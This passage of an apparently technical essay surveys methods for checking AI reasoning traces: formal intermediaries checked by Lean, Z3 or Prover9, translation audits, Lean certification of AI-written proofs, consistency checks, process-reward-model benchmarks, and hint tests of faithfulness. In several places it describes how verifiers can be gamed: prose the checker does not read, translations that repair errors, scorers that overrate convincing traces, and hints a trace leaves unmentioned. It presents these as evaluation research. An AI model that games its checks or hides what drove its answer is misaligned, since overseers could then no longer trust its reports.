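The obvious way to check reasoning traces with Lean is to have the model write a Lean proof after each step. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) tried this with a 7-billion-parameter model in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*. Few of the model's proofs compiled, and those that did were often a single general-purpose tactic that bore little resemblance to the prose step.

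In their alternative, PRoSFI, the model reasons in prose and then writes a structured list of its steps. Each entry has a label, the premises or earlier steps it depends on (fewer than five), a conclusion in formal notation and the name of the rule used. The model doesn't have to prove anything, because a program turns each entry into a small, separate problem and passes it to Lean, Z3 or Prover9.

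In one of their examples, the premises are that Hattie has moral courage, that everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles, and that Hattie gains community respect if she does so. The question is whether the statement that Hattie does *not* gain community respect is true. In its first entry, the trained model cites the first two premises and concludes that Hattie stands up for her principles. In its second, it cites the first entry and the remaining premise and concludes that she gains respect, so the answer is "false".

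The reward depends on both the answer and the steps:

| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer, every step verified | 1.0 |
| Right answer, at least one step not verified | 0.3 |
| Wrong answer in the required format | 0.1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

This changes the advantages that GRPO, the training procedure, would assign to the two pen traces. With an outcome reward, the valid and invalid traces both had an advantage of +1, and the two wrong answers had −1. Under PRoSFI's scheme, the four rewards would be 1.0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives advantages of about +1.69, −0.20, −0.74 and −0.74. Training would then make the invalid trace slightly less likely, even though its answer is right. This only works if the model sometimes produces a trace that passes verification. If neither trace with a right answer had passed, the rewards would be 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the advantages would be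 +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as with the outcome reward.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 769 problems from ProverQA, a synthetic set of logic puzzles, after removing those whose answer was "uncertain". They compared PRoSFI with training on answers and format alone, testing both on ProverQA's hard problems and on 128 even harder ones that they generated. Soundness is the share of all outputs with a right answer and valid reasoning, as judged by the AI model GPT-OSS-120B.

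| Test set | Training reward | Right answers | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Answer and format only | 91.3% | 22.0% |
| Hard | PRoSFI | 93.0% | 76.1% |
| Harder, newly generated | Answer and format only | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| Harder, newly generated | PRoSFI | 91.9% | 56.1% |

Before training, the model answered 46.0% of the hard problems correctly, with a soundness of 9.0%. Answer-only training doubled its accuracy, but the judge rated the reasoning valid for only about a quarter of the correct answers. With PRoSFI, that share was about four fifths, and accuracy did not fall. The direct Lean method earned the full reward on only 13.8% of hard problems and 4.4% of the harder ones. Chen and colleagues write that it lowered both accuracy and soundness compared with answer-only training, but their table shows soundness rising to 33.1% on the hard set.

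The errors that remained after answer-only training are easy to miss in prose. In one trace, the model reasoned from "community-oriented" to "not self-centered" to "selfless", although the premises didn't link these descriptions. In another, it concluded that someone had overcome a challenge because he was facing adversity and either staying motivated or pursuing his goals. Both inferences sound natural, but a prover rejects them because it uses only the given premises.

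Chen and colleagues also trained a model on puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The training puzzles had three to seven characters. On puzzles with eight, answer-only training produced 94.3% correct answers and 47.9% soundness, while PRoSFI produced 97.4% correct answers and 80.9% soundness.

The soundness figures come from an AI judge rather than the prover, so they provide a useful independent test of the reward but may reflect the judge's mistakes. Chen and colleagues examined ten outputs from each method by hand. They agreed with the judge on all ten from answer-only training and found it slightly too strict on the PRoSFI outputs. Five of the ten PRoSFI outputs still contained an invalid deduction, compared with eight of the ten from answer-only training. Ten outputs are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that some invalid reasoning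 remained after PRoSFI training.

A perfect score from the prover doesn't guarantee that the prose is valid. The prover checks only the structured list, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the list may leave out part of the reasoning. A model could earn the full reward of 1.0 for a muddled argument followed by a list that passes the check. ProverQA also supplies every premise and answer option in formal notation, so the model has to formalize only its own conclusions. Most questions people ask don't come with formalized premises.

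Formal checkers can also be used beyond such questions, by labeling training data for a process reward model. FOVER, as described in *VeriBound* (Rahman and Alsharari, 2026), uses Z3 to label steps in formal logic problems and the proof assistant Isabelle to label steps in mathematical proofs. This avoids the noise of labels estimated from continuations and the cost of annotators. According to Rahman and Alsharari, scorers trained on these labels also improved at checking ordinary mathematics and natural-language reasoning. On those tasks, though, the scorer estimates validity like any other process reward model, so its verdicts carry no formal guarantee.

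### Telling a bad step from a bad translation

A solver may reject a step because of a mistake in the reasoning or in the translation. Suppose a translator turns "10% off" into *d* = 0.10, as if the shop took ten cents off the order. The solver would then reject the correct step "10% of 36 is 3.60" and give *d* = 0.10 as the counterexample.

*SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these cases by translating each trace twice. A language model turns the question and trace directly into a program in Prolog, a language for stating facts and rules. It also restates each step in stricter wording that exposes hidden assumptions, and turns that version into a second program. If the programs differ greatly in their facts, constraints or the claim to be checked, SymDiag classes the problem as a translation error. It does the same if a failure disappears after a small change that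 the text permits, such as renaming a variable. For the pen trace, the problem would show up if one program had *d* = 0.10 and the other had *d* = *t* ÷ 10.

Once a translation has passed this audit, SymDiag runs both tests that the pen trace needs. It checks whether the premises accumulated so far can all be true together, and whether the new claim follows from the premises before it. If a step fails, SymDiag reports it with evidence, such as a counterexample or a missing premise, which a model can use to revise the trace.

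Cui and colleagues tested SymDiag on 240 hand-checked traces, thirty from each of eight datasets in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. They call a trace "faithful" if its answer is right and it has no detectable defect, which is closer to validity than to faithfulness as defined earlier. SymDiag scored 70.7 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of a scorer's detections that are right with the share of real cases it detects. It did better than an AI judge, a reward model and an earlier Isabelle-based method, but still made many mistakes. Removing the step-by-step solver checks lowered the score most, and removing the translation audit also lowered it substantially.

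The audit makes the pipeline more reliable. Before it ran, 20.1% of cases had what Cui and colleagues count as translation errors, and three rounds of feedback brought that close to zero. The share of cases that passed rose from 53.4% to 81.4%. But these errors are syntax failures, meaning badly formed Prolog programs, and a well-formed program with the wrong meaning is harder to catch.

For example, a translator might write "orders over 30 euros" as *t* ≥ 30. This makes no difference for an order of twelve pens, but for ten pens, which cost exactly 30 euros, the solver would wrongly require a discount. It would reject a trace that charges 30 euros and accept one that charges 27. Comparing two translations helps only if one of them translates the phrase correctly, and in SymDiag the same model writes both.

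A translator can also err in the other direction, because adding enough missing premises can make almost any step valid. The step "the treaty was unpopular, so the government fell" is valid if the translator adds that governments always fall after signing unpopular treaties, and invalid otherwise. The solver is exact, but its verdict depends on which premises the translator added.

### What a Lean check certifies

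Several very long AI-written proofs appeared with Lean code in the autumn of 2026. The best checked is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the help of the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could read it all. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in a joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reproduces in full. They had checked four things:

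- The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof file.
- The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib.
- The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel accepted it, as did several other checkers. Two of these come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

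ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds, citing a log kept by Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that all 175,187 modules compiled and the main theorems relied only on the three standard axioms. According to the log, a rebuild on an isolated machine exactly reproduced the exported file of more than 61 billion bytes.

These precautions are necessary because a Lean file can compile without proving anything of interest. Its author can add an axiom that assumes the result, misstate the theorem so that it becomes trivial, or include code that interferes with the check. Contradictory premises are a danger here too, because they make a theorem true whatever it concludes. In December 2025, members of the Lean community (2025) discussed Comparator, one of the tools later used on the Riemann proof, and how to specify a theorem so that others can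 check that a proof proves it. One member recalled that users had immediately found many ways to cheat a proposed blockchain system for verified Lean proofs.

Only the first of the four checks requires people to compare ordinary mathematics with its formal version, and they compare one short statement instead of 17 million lines. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported on that statement more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier. This is very strong evidence that the theorem is true, but it is no evidence about a prose argument, because Alpöge published only a four-page note with the code. He wrote that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*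 (2026).

OpenAI announced in October that an unreleased model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics, has a consistent mathematical foundation. Proving this is the first half of a famous open problem. The proof was written both in prose and in Lean code. A committee of five outside physicists then checked that about a million lines of Lean corresponded to the problem, and said on 10 November that it was satisfied. The committee confirmed the result without vouching for the written reasoning. According to Mint, it had published the code but not the 1,147-page prose proof, which its members did not claim to understand fully.

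### When the prose and the proof differ

On 8 September, OpenAI released its solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, as both a 166-page paper and a Lean version, so the two can be compared directly. Mathematicians interviewed in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct but had learned little from it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, then compared parts of the paper with the Lean code and found that they didn't match.

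One mismatch is in a lemma about an operation that turns one function into another. The lemma limits how large the new function and its first *m* derivatives can be, given the size of the original function and its derivatives. In the paper, controlling *m* + 4 derivatives of the original is enough. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker and doesn't establish the paper's bound. Both proofs add up an infinite series, but the Lean proof uses one whose terms shrink faster, which requires controlling one more derivative.

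The paper and the code also give different bounds on a term involving the fluid's pressure. The paper's bound depends on one measure of the difference between two solutions. The code's bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies from place to place, and its proof uses different inequalities.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean check provides no assurance that the paper's proof is right, though they don't claim that the proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. That would explain the mismatch, but it would also mean that the proof Lean checked is not the one in the paper.

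A much simpler example shows how this can happen. The theorem is that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. Bastounis and colleagues wrote a false proof based on the factorization (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original polynomial equals 1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument as a Lean proof that compiles. The model used the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid proof of the theorem.

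This is good enough for a user who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it fails as a way of scoring the written argument, because it certifies an invalid one. Bastounis and colleagues trace the problem to the usual procedure, in which the AI revises its translation until Lean accepts it. Lean checks that the code proves the theorem and has no access to the original prose, so a translation that repairs a mistake in the prose still passes. A translator that did the same with the invalid pen trace would change 4.60 to 3.60, and both pen traces would pass.

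A scorer meant to judge the trace must therefore preserve the trace's errors in the formal version. PRoSFI and SymDiag come closer to this than whole-proof translation does, because they formalize each intermediate claim separately. A person can put "10% of 36 is 4.60" next to *d* = 4.60 and see that they match. On a long trace, though, another language model will probably have to make that comparison. Bastounis and colleagues point out that translating the Lean proof back into prose doesn't solve this, since someone must then check the second translation too. They also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve, even in principle. This is a worst-case result, so we can infer little from it about how often a translator would misread a short calculation.

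Many AI-written proofs have no formal version. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model that it had given roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Three papers were withdrawn within two days because experts found a significant error, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worries about the majority that Lean has not checked. For these, readers depend on expert review of the prose.

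### Contradictions between answers

When a question has no known answer and no practical formal version, such as whether a company will still exist in ten years, a scorer can still look for contradictions between a model's answers to related questions. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr set out this approach in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) for models that might outperform the people evaluating them. They reasoned that evaluators could still find mistakes where a model's decisions broke simple logical rules.

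Researchers tested AI systems for contradictions in chess evaluations, forecasts and legal decisions. A strong chess engine gave opposing evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4, then a leading model, forecast that sports records would move back and forth over time, although a record can only improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. The researchers could identify these contradictions without knowing the best move, the future record or the right decision on bail.

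The simplest test asks a question and its negation. If a model gives a probability *a* that a statement is true and a probability *b* that it is false, the two should add up to 1. One of the two statements is true and the other is not, so the correct values are 1 and 0 in some order. The errors in *a* and *b* must therefore add up to at least the distance between *a* + *b* and 1:

error in *a* + error in *b* ≥ |*a* + *b* − 1|

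Suppose three models estimate whether the pen order costs more than 32 euros and, separately, whether it costs 32 euros or less. The order costs 32.40 euros, so the first statement is true.

| Model | "More than 32" | "32 or less" | Sum | Error proved by the test | Actual total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 |

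Model A's two probabilities can't both be right, because they add up to 1.20 instead of 1. Even a model that is unsure of the price shouldn't give them, because it would lose money betting on them. If A treats its probabilities as fair prices, it will pay 0.70 euros for a ticket worth 1 euro if the order costs more than 32 euros, and 0.50 euros for a ticket worth 1 euro if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so A spends 1.20 euros to get 1 euro back, whatever the pens cost.

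Model B passes the test perfectly, but its answers to both questions are badly wrong and much further from the truth than those of Model A, which failed. An inconsistency proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one, and consistent answers can all be wrong. Ranking the three models by consistency would put B level with C and ahead of A.

The same test works for more than two outcomes. If a model gives a 20% chance that the order costs less than 32 euros, 60% that it costs between 32 and 33, and 40% that it costs more than 33, the total is 120%, and at least one figure is too high. Comparing related thresholds provides another check, because the order can't be more likely to cost over 33 euros than over 32.

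Comparisons should be transitive. If a model judges that shop X is cheaper than shop Y, Y is cheaper than Z, and Z is cheaper than X, no set of prices can make all three judgments true. Checking for such cycles applies the solver's test to a collection of answers instead of the steps of one trace. Passing once means little, because three yes-or-no comparisons have eight possible outcomes and only two form a cycle, so a model that guesses at random passes 75% of the time. A model that always picks the shop whose name comes first in the alphabet passes every time.

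Failing the test is conclusive only if the questions are related in the way the tester assumes. For example, the answers to "Does the order cost more than 32 euros?" and "Does it cost less than 32 euros?" are both "no" if the price is exactly 32 euros. A tester who treats these questions as opposites could wrongly mark a model as inconsistent for answering "no" to both. This is the same kind of error a translator makes by confusing "over 30 euros" with "30 euros or more".

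A scorer can apply these tests to a trace by asking the model about one of its steps as a separate question. If the trace gives 10% of 36 as 4.60 and the model answers 3.60 when asked separately, at least one answer is wrong. The test misses any mistake the model makes both times. Contradictions within a single trace need more care, because models often correct themselves. If a trace contains "10% of 36 is 4.60" and then "wait, 10% of 36 is 3.60", the solver will find a contradiction if it treats both sentences as premises. The translator has to recognize the retraction and remove the earlier claim before the solver can check whether the final price follows.

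## How often the scorers are wrong

Researchers measure how often a scorer errs by testing it on traces whose mistakes they already know. They usually have experts mark the mistakes in model-written solutions, then compare the scorer's verdicts with those marks. In the most common test, the scorer must identify the first invalid step or report that there is none. For the invalid pen trace, the correct answer is "step 3". A scorer that answers "step 4" gets no credit, even though it correctly rejected the trace.

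Researchers usually combine a scorer's accuracy on flawed traces and on flawless ones in an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × flawed accuracy × flawless accuracy ÷ (flawed accuracy + flawless accuracy)

A scorer that passes every trace is right about all the flawless ones and none of the flawed ones. An ordinary average would give it 50%, but its F1 score is 0. (Cui and colleagues' F1 score for SymDiag was a different measure.)

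### Finding the first error

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind, built from 3,400 solutions. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, and the problems range from school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. For each set of problems, Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers.

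The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed an exam for the job. They still hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Three experts checked each solution, and a fourth and fifth joined if the first three disagreed. If no three experts gave the same verdict, Zheng and colleagues discarded the solution, which happened about 30% of the time. The table covers the solutions they kept.

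| Problem set | Right answers with an invalid trace | First three experts agreed (flawed solutions) | First three experts agreed (flawless solutions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school) | 3.5% | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competition) | 18.8% | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 51.8% | 47.8% | 80.1% |

On Omni-MATH, more than half of the solutions with correct answers had invalid reasoning traces. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the experts also counted missing justifications as errors, so the share for current models may be quite different. Answer checking and expert review of the reasoning can still be compared directly, because both were applied to the same solutions.

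The experts agreed less often as the problems got harder, especially about flawed solutions, partly because experts who all reject a solution can still disagree about where it first goes wrong. These figures leave out the discarded solutions, so agreement on everything the experts read was lower. ProcessBench therefore tests scorers only on solutions the experts could agree on, which probably makes the scorers look more accurate than they would be on the full set.

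In the 2024 tests, Math-Shepherd, the scorer trained on labels from continuations, had an average F1 of 31.5. A scorer trained on PRM800K's human labels reached 56.5. The best general-purpose models, prompted to act as judges, scored higher. GPT-4o reached 61.9, and o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, reached 87.9.

Trained scorers have improved since. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a score of 78.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model with 72 billion parameters. Scorers from the same family were still the strongest overall in Gan and colleagues' comparison of September 2026. In November, *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reported 75.8 for a new scorer with 14 billion parameters. The highest figure in the *GPRM* table is still the 87.9 for o1-mini, but the only other proprietary judge listed for ProcessBench is GPT-4o, so the table doesn't show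 how well the leading models of 2026 would do.

In many of the failures on this test, the scorer notices an error but places it at the wrong step. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a scorer that saw only the steps so far found the first error in 49.2% of cases, put it in the wrong place in 37.6% and missed it in 13.2%. When the scorer also saw the later steps, the share of misplaced errors fell to 15.7%. Zhang and colleagues explain that some exploratory steps look wrong until later steps make use of them. Someone who only wants to accept or reject whole traces would be less affected by these placement mistakes than the F1 scores suggest.

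### Planted errors and other tasks

PRMBench takes a different approach. As Pandit and colleagues describe it, its developers started with fully correct solutions from PRM800K and had a language model insert errors. This lets them test each type of error separately, but planted errors may not resemble the ones that models make on their own. Zhang and colleagues give scores on both tests, out of 100:

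| Scorer | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 31.5 | 47.0 |
| Scorer trained on PRM800K | 56.5 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o | 61.9 | 66.8 |
| o1-mini | 87.9 | 68.8 |
| GPRM, 14 billion parameters | 75.8 | 74.6 |

GPRM scores 12 points below o1-mini on ProcessBench but almost 6 points above it on PRMBench. This may be partly because GPRM's training data is more like PRMBench than ProcessBench. Zhang and colleagues trained it partly on planted errors and partly on difficult examples from PRM800K.

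Zhang and colleagues also applied their scorer to records of AI agents working in simulated households and web shops, among other settings. It found the earliest error in 54.0% of the records, compared with 28.0% for GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt and 45.0% for a debugging method built on GPT-4.1. A scorer trained on mathematics can therefore be of some use elsewhere, but this one missed the earliest error in 46% of the records.

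### Does skill at one criterion carry over?

Lee and Hockenmaier used published results to investigate whether scorers that are good at judging one criterion are also good at judging another. On REVEAL, a test based on commonsense questions, they found only a weak correlation between scorers' performance on groundedness and on validity. One scorer was a cross-encoder, which reads two texts together and estimates whether one supports the other. It judged groundedness well but scored more than 10 points below the AI judges on validity. Such models learn to compare a statement with a source, which is more useful for checking that a trace has copied the price of a pen correctly than for checking an inference.

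Validity and coherence were much more closely related. Lee and Hockenmaier compared scores for detecting two of PRMBench's nine classes of error: contradictory steps, which they treat as a validity problem, and missing premises, which they treat as a coherence problem. Scorers that did well on one usually did well on the other, though not necessarily equally well. Zhang and colleagues' larger scorer got 76.1 for contradictions and 65.9 for missing premises.

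Lee and Hockenmaier compared validity and utility using scorers' results on ProcessBench and in best-of-N selection, which counts only final answers. The R² was 0.69, so differences on one test accounted for about 69% of the variation on the other. Some of this correlation may arise because stronger base models do better at everything. Among scorers with the same base model, those trained on labels from continuations were still worse at finding invalid steps, as described earlier.

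### Mistakes in olympiad proofs

Most ProcessBench problems have a single answer that a program can check. For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues collected 80 recent olympiad problems, most of them open-ended, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions. Experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions and found 780 of the steps incorrect. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct.

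The marking was strict. A step that used an earlier mistake counted as incorrect, so "36 minus 4.60 is 31.40" would fail in the pen problem even though it follows from the previous step. A step that relied on a theorem or an earlier claim also had to state and apply it correctly.

The table compares F1 scores on both tests for finding the first error. The last column gives the F1 score for the easier task of accepting or rejecting a whole solution.

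| Scorer | ProcessBench, first error | Hard2Verify, first error | Hard2Verify, whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | not reported | 69.7 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not reported | 52.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 | 64.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.0 | 2.5 | 28.2 |

The weaker scorers failed because they marked nearly every step as correct. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. The experts rejected the step, but Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, marked it correct without mentioning the gap. Such leniency is dangerous because it lets flawed proofs pass with no errors marked.

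More careful checking helped the stronger models. When GPT-5 marked every step and Pandit and colleagues worked out the first error from its marks, its score rose from 69.7 to 75.7. Letting gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, reason for longer raised its score for marking individual steps from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking a majority vote over up to sixteen quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference. Voting had worked well for Rahman and colleagues, but their problems were generally easier, and quick verdicts on a hard proof may all miss the same gap. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) reports that adjusting a scorer's internal activations beat a vote over eight verdicts by 2.2 points on Hard2Verify and used a seventh of the computation.

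Pandit and colleagues also had the three models check their own solutions. A model's marks usually agreed with the experts' on a larger share of steps than the model had got right. Pandit and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving. However, this is a low bar, because a model that got 60% of its steps right and then marked every step correct would agree with the experts on 60% of steps without finding a single error.

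### Grading whole proofs

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) compared newer AI graders with experts on 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. The experts read each proof to the end instead of stopping at the first error, because many proofs contain a minor error, such as a mistake in notation, before the one that invalidates them. They marked errors as fatal or recoverable and suggested corrections.

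A grader had to decide whether each proof was valid and explain why. Another model then compared the explanation with the experts' analysis. It agreed with human assessors on this task 96.7% of the time. The last column counts an invalid proof only if the grader rejected it and gave a sound explanation.

| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected with a sound explanation |
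|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5 caught about twice as many invalid proofs as Claude Opus 4.8, but it also rejected about a fifth of the valid ones. Even when it was right to reject a proof, its explanation was often wrong or incomplete, which matters if a person or another model uses the explanation to repair the proof.

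Scorers are probably wrong less often on ordinary proofs than these rates suggest. Kong and colleagues removed proofs that were trivial to judge and kept plausible ones on which a screening model gave inconsistent verdicts, so most of the test cases are difficult.

Kong and colleagues also trained their own grader on about 2,000 expert annotations. It checks each proof eight times and accepts the proof only if all eight checks pass. Suppose that an invalid proof has a 70% chance of passing each check and a valid proof has a 97% chance. If the checks are independent, the invalid proof has about a 6% chance of passing all eight, and the valid proof has about a 78% chance. Requiring all eight to pass therefore catches many more errors than a single check would, but it also rejects more valid proofs. In practice the checks are unlikely to be independent, so the gain will be smaller. The grader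 reached an F1 of 82.1 on proofs set aside for testing, well ahead of GPT-5.5.

When this grader marked new proofs, the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 64.5 out of 100 on undergraduate problems and 48.9 on doctoral ones. Leading models score much higher in HMMT, a competition in which only the final answer counts. The problems are different too, so checking the reasoning may not explain the whole gap. The ProcessBench figures for right answers with invalid traces are better evidence of the effect of checking the reasoning.

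### Grading research mathematics

Graders of new research mathematics have no official solution to consult unless the people who set the problem already have one. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published *First Proof*, a set of ten questions from their own research, and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. According to The Sociable, the team found that AI systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten questions, but only two held up under expert review. The confident writing therefore did not help distinguish good proofs from bad ones.

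AI companies and others then had a week to try the questions. The organizers didn't grade these attempts, as *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) explains, so the results depended on whichever experts examined them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. The company tried all ten questions with an internal model. After hearing from experts, it thought at least five of its proofs were likely to be correct. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts found a mistake in another proof that the company had been confident about. Google DeepMind's Aletheia system appeared to solve six questions, but experts disagreed about one of them, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

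The organizers ran a second, formal round from March to June, with four AI systems and ten new problems. The specialists they paid to grade the proofs met at Harvard for two days. Reviewing a typical mathematical proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. A proof passed if its flaws were minor and easy to fix, which is roughly the standard journals use to accept a paper with minor revisions. Some proofs were borderline, so the final scores were slightly uncertain.

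One of the four systems was ProofCouncil. According to *ProofCouncil* (2026), the referees judged its proofs for six of the ten problems correct up to minor revisions, found partial progress on a seventh, and rejected its proofs for two more. The system submitted nothing for the tenth because of technical failures. Expert review is still the standard for evaluating AI graders of research proofs, but it is slow, and experts can disagree about the same proof.

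### From error rates to wrong verdicts

The number of wrong verdicts depends on the scorer's error rates and on how many traces are invalid. If 200 of 1,000 traces are invalid, a scorer that catches 80% of these but wrongly rejects 10% of the valid ones will give 120 wrong verdicts, accepting 40 invalid traces and rejecting 80 valid ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 720 | 80 | 800 |
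| Invalid | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

Of the 760 accepted traces, 40 (about 5%) are invalid. Of the 240 rejected traces, 80 (a third) are valid. The scorer rejects only one valid trace in ten, but valid traces are four times as common as invalid ones, so they still make up a large share of the rejected traces.

The same scorer gives very different results when the share of invalid traces changes:

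| Invalid traces per 1,000 | Accepted traces that are invalid | Rejected traces that are valid |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5% | 86% |
| 200 | 5% | 33% |
| 500 | 18% | 11% |
| 800 | 47% | 3% |

The last row has the same failure rate as the ten confident First Proof attempts, eight of which were wrong. At that rate, almost half of the proofs the scorer accepts are invalid. An F1 score can't show this difference because it combines the two accuracies without accounting for how common invalid traces are.

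In Kong and colleagues' results, the stricter grader accepted fewer invalid proofs but rejected more valid ones. If 200 of 1,000 proofs were invalid and the measured rates held, Claude Opus 4.8 would accept 895 proofs, 124 of them invalid, and reject 29 valid ones. GPT-5.5 would accept only 53 invalid proofs but reject 169 valid ones. A developer who wants to collect trustworthy proofs would prefer GPT-5.5, while one who has experts to check every accepted proof might prefer Opus because it rejects fewer valid proofs.

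Scorer errors also distort estimates of how often a model reasons validly. In the original example, 80% of the traces are valid, but the scorer accepts only 76%. If its error rates are known, a simple formula corrects the estimate:

true invalid share = (rejected share − false rejection rate) ÷ (catch rate − false rejection rate)

In this example, the corrected share is (0.24 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.20, which matches the true share. The correction depends on accurate error rates, which have to be measured on similar traces. A scorer's accuracy can change greatly with the material, as when Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify.

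### Why the highest score can mislead

Developers often generate many traces and keep the one with the highest score. A trace can come first because it is good or because the scorer overrated it. Picking the highest score therefore favours overrated traces, and generating more traces makes a large scoring error more likely.

Suppose only 10% of a model's traces on a hard problem are valid. The scorer gives every valid trace 0.90 and 99% of invalid traces 0.20, but the other 1% of invalid traces contain such convincing mistakes that they get 0.98. This scorer is excellent by ordinary standards, since it is wrong about fewer than 1% of all traces.

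| Traces to choose from | Chance that the highest-scored trace is valid |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 30 | 73% |
| 100 | 40% |
| 1,000 | about 0.01% |

More traces help at first because they make it more likely that at least one is valid. Once there is almost certainly a valid trace, adding more mainly raises the chance of an invalid one that the scorer overrates. Among 100 traces, there is a 60% chance of at least one overrated trace, and an overrated trace always gets the highest score.

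The decline depends on the overrated traces scoring higher than the valid ones. If both scored 0.90 and the developer broke ties at random, the share of invalid winners would level off at about 8%. In OpenAI's 2023 experiment, a process reward model that chose among 1,860 solutions per problem still did better than taking the most common answer, so it can't have mostly picked overrated solutions with wrong answers. But the experiment checked only final answers, so it would have counted an overrated solution with a right answer as a success.

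A scorer can catch a much larger share of the invalid traces in an ordinary sample than among the traces it scores highest. To find out how many of the highest-scoring traces are invalid, a developer needs experts to check a sample of them.

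## Whether a valid trace shows how the answer was reached

A trace can be valid or faithful without being both. A model might already have the price of the pens before it writes out four correct steps, in which case the trace is valid but unfaithful. If the model really worked from the 4.60 in its trace, the trace is faithful in that respect even if the reasoning is invalid.

To find out whether the model used the steps it wrote, researchers have to change the question or the trace and see what happens to the answer. Reading the trace more closely won't show this. For example, they can add a hint to the question, such as a note that a professor favours a particular price, and check whether the trace mentions it.

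### Planting a hint

A hint test uses multiple-choice questions and has four stages:

1. The model answers a question, and the researchers record its choice.
2. They ask again, with a hint that points to a different option.
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. A judge, usually another language model, checks whether the trace mentions the hint.

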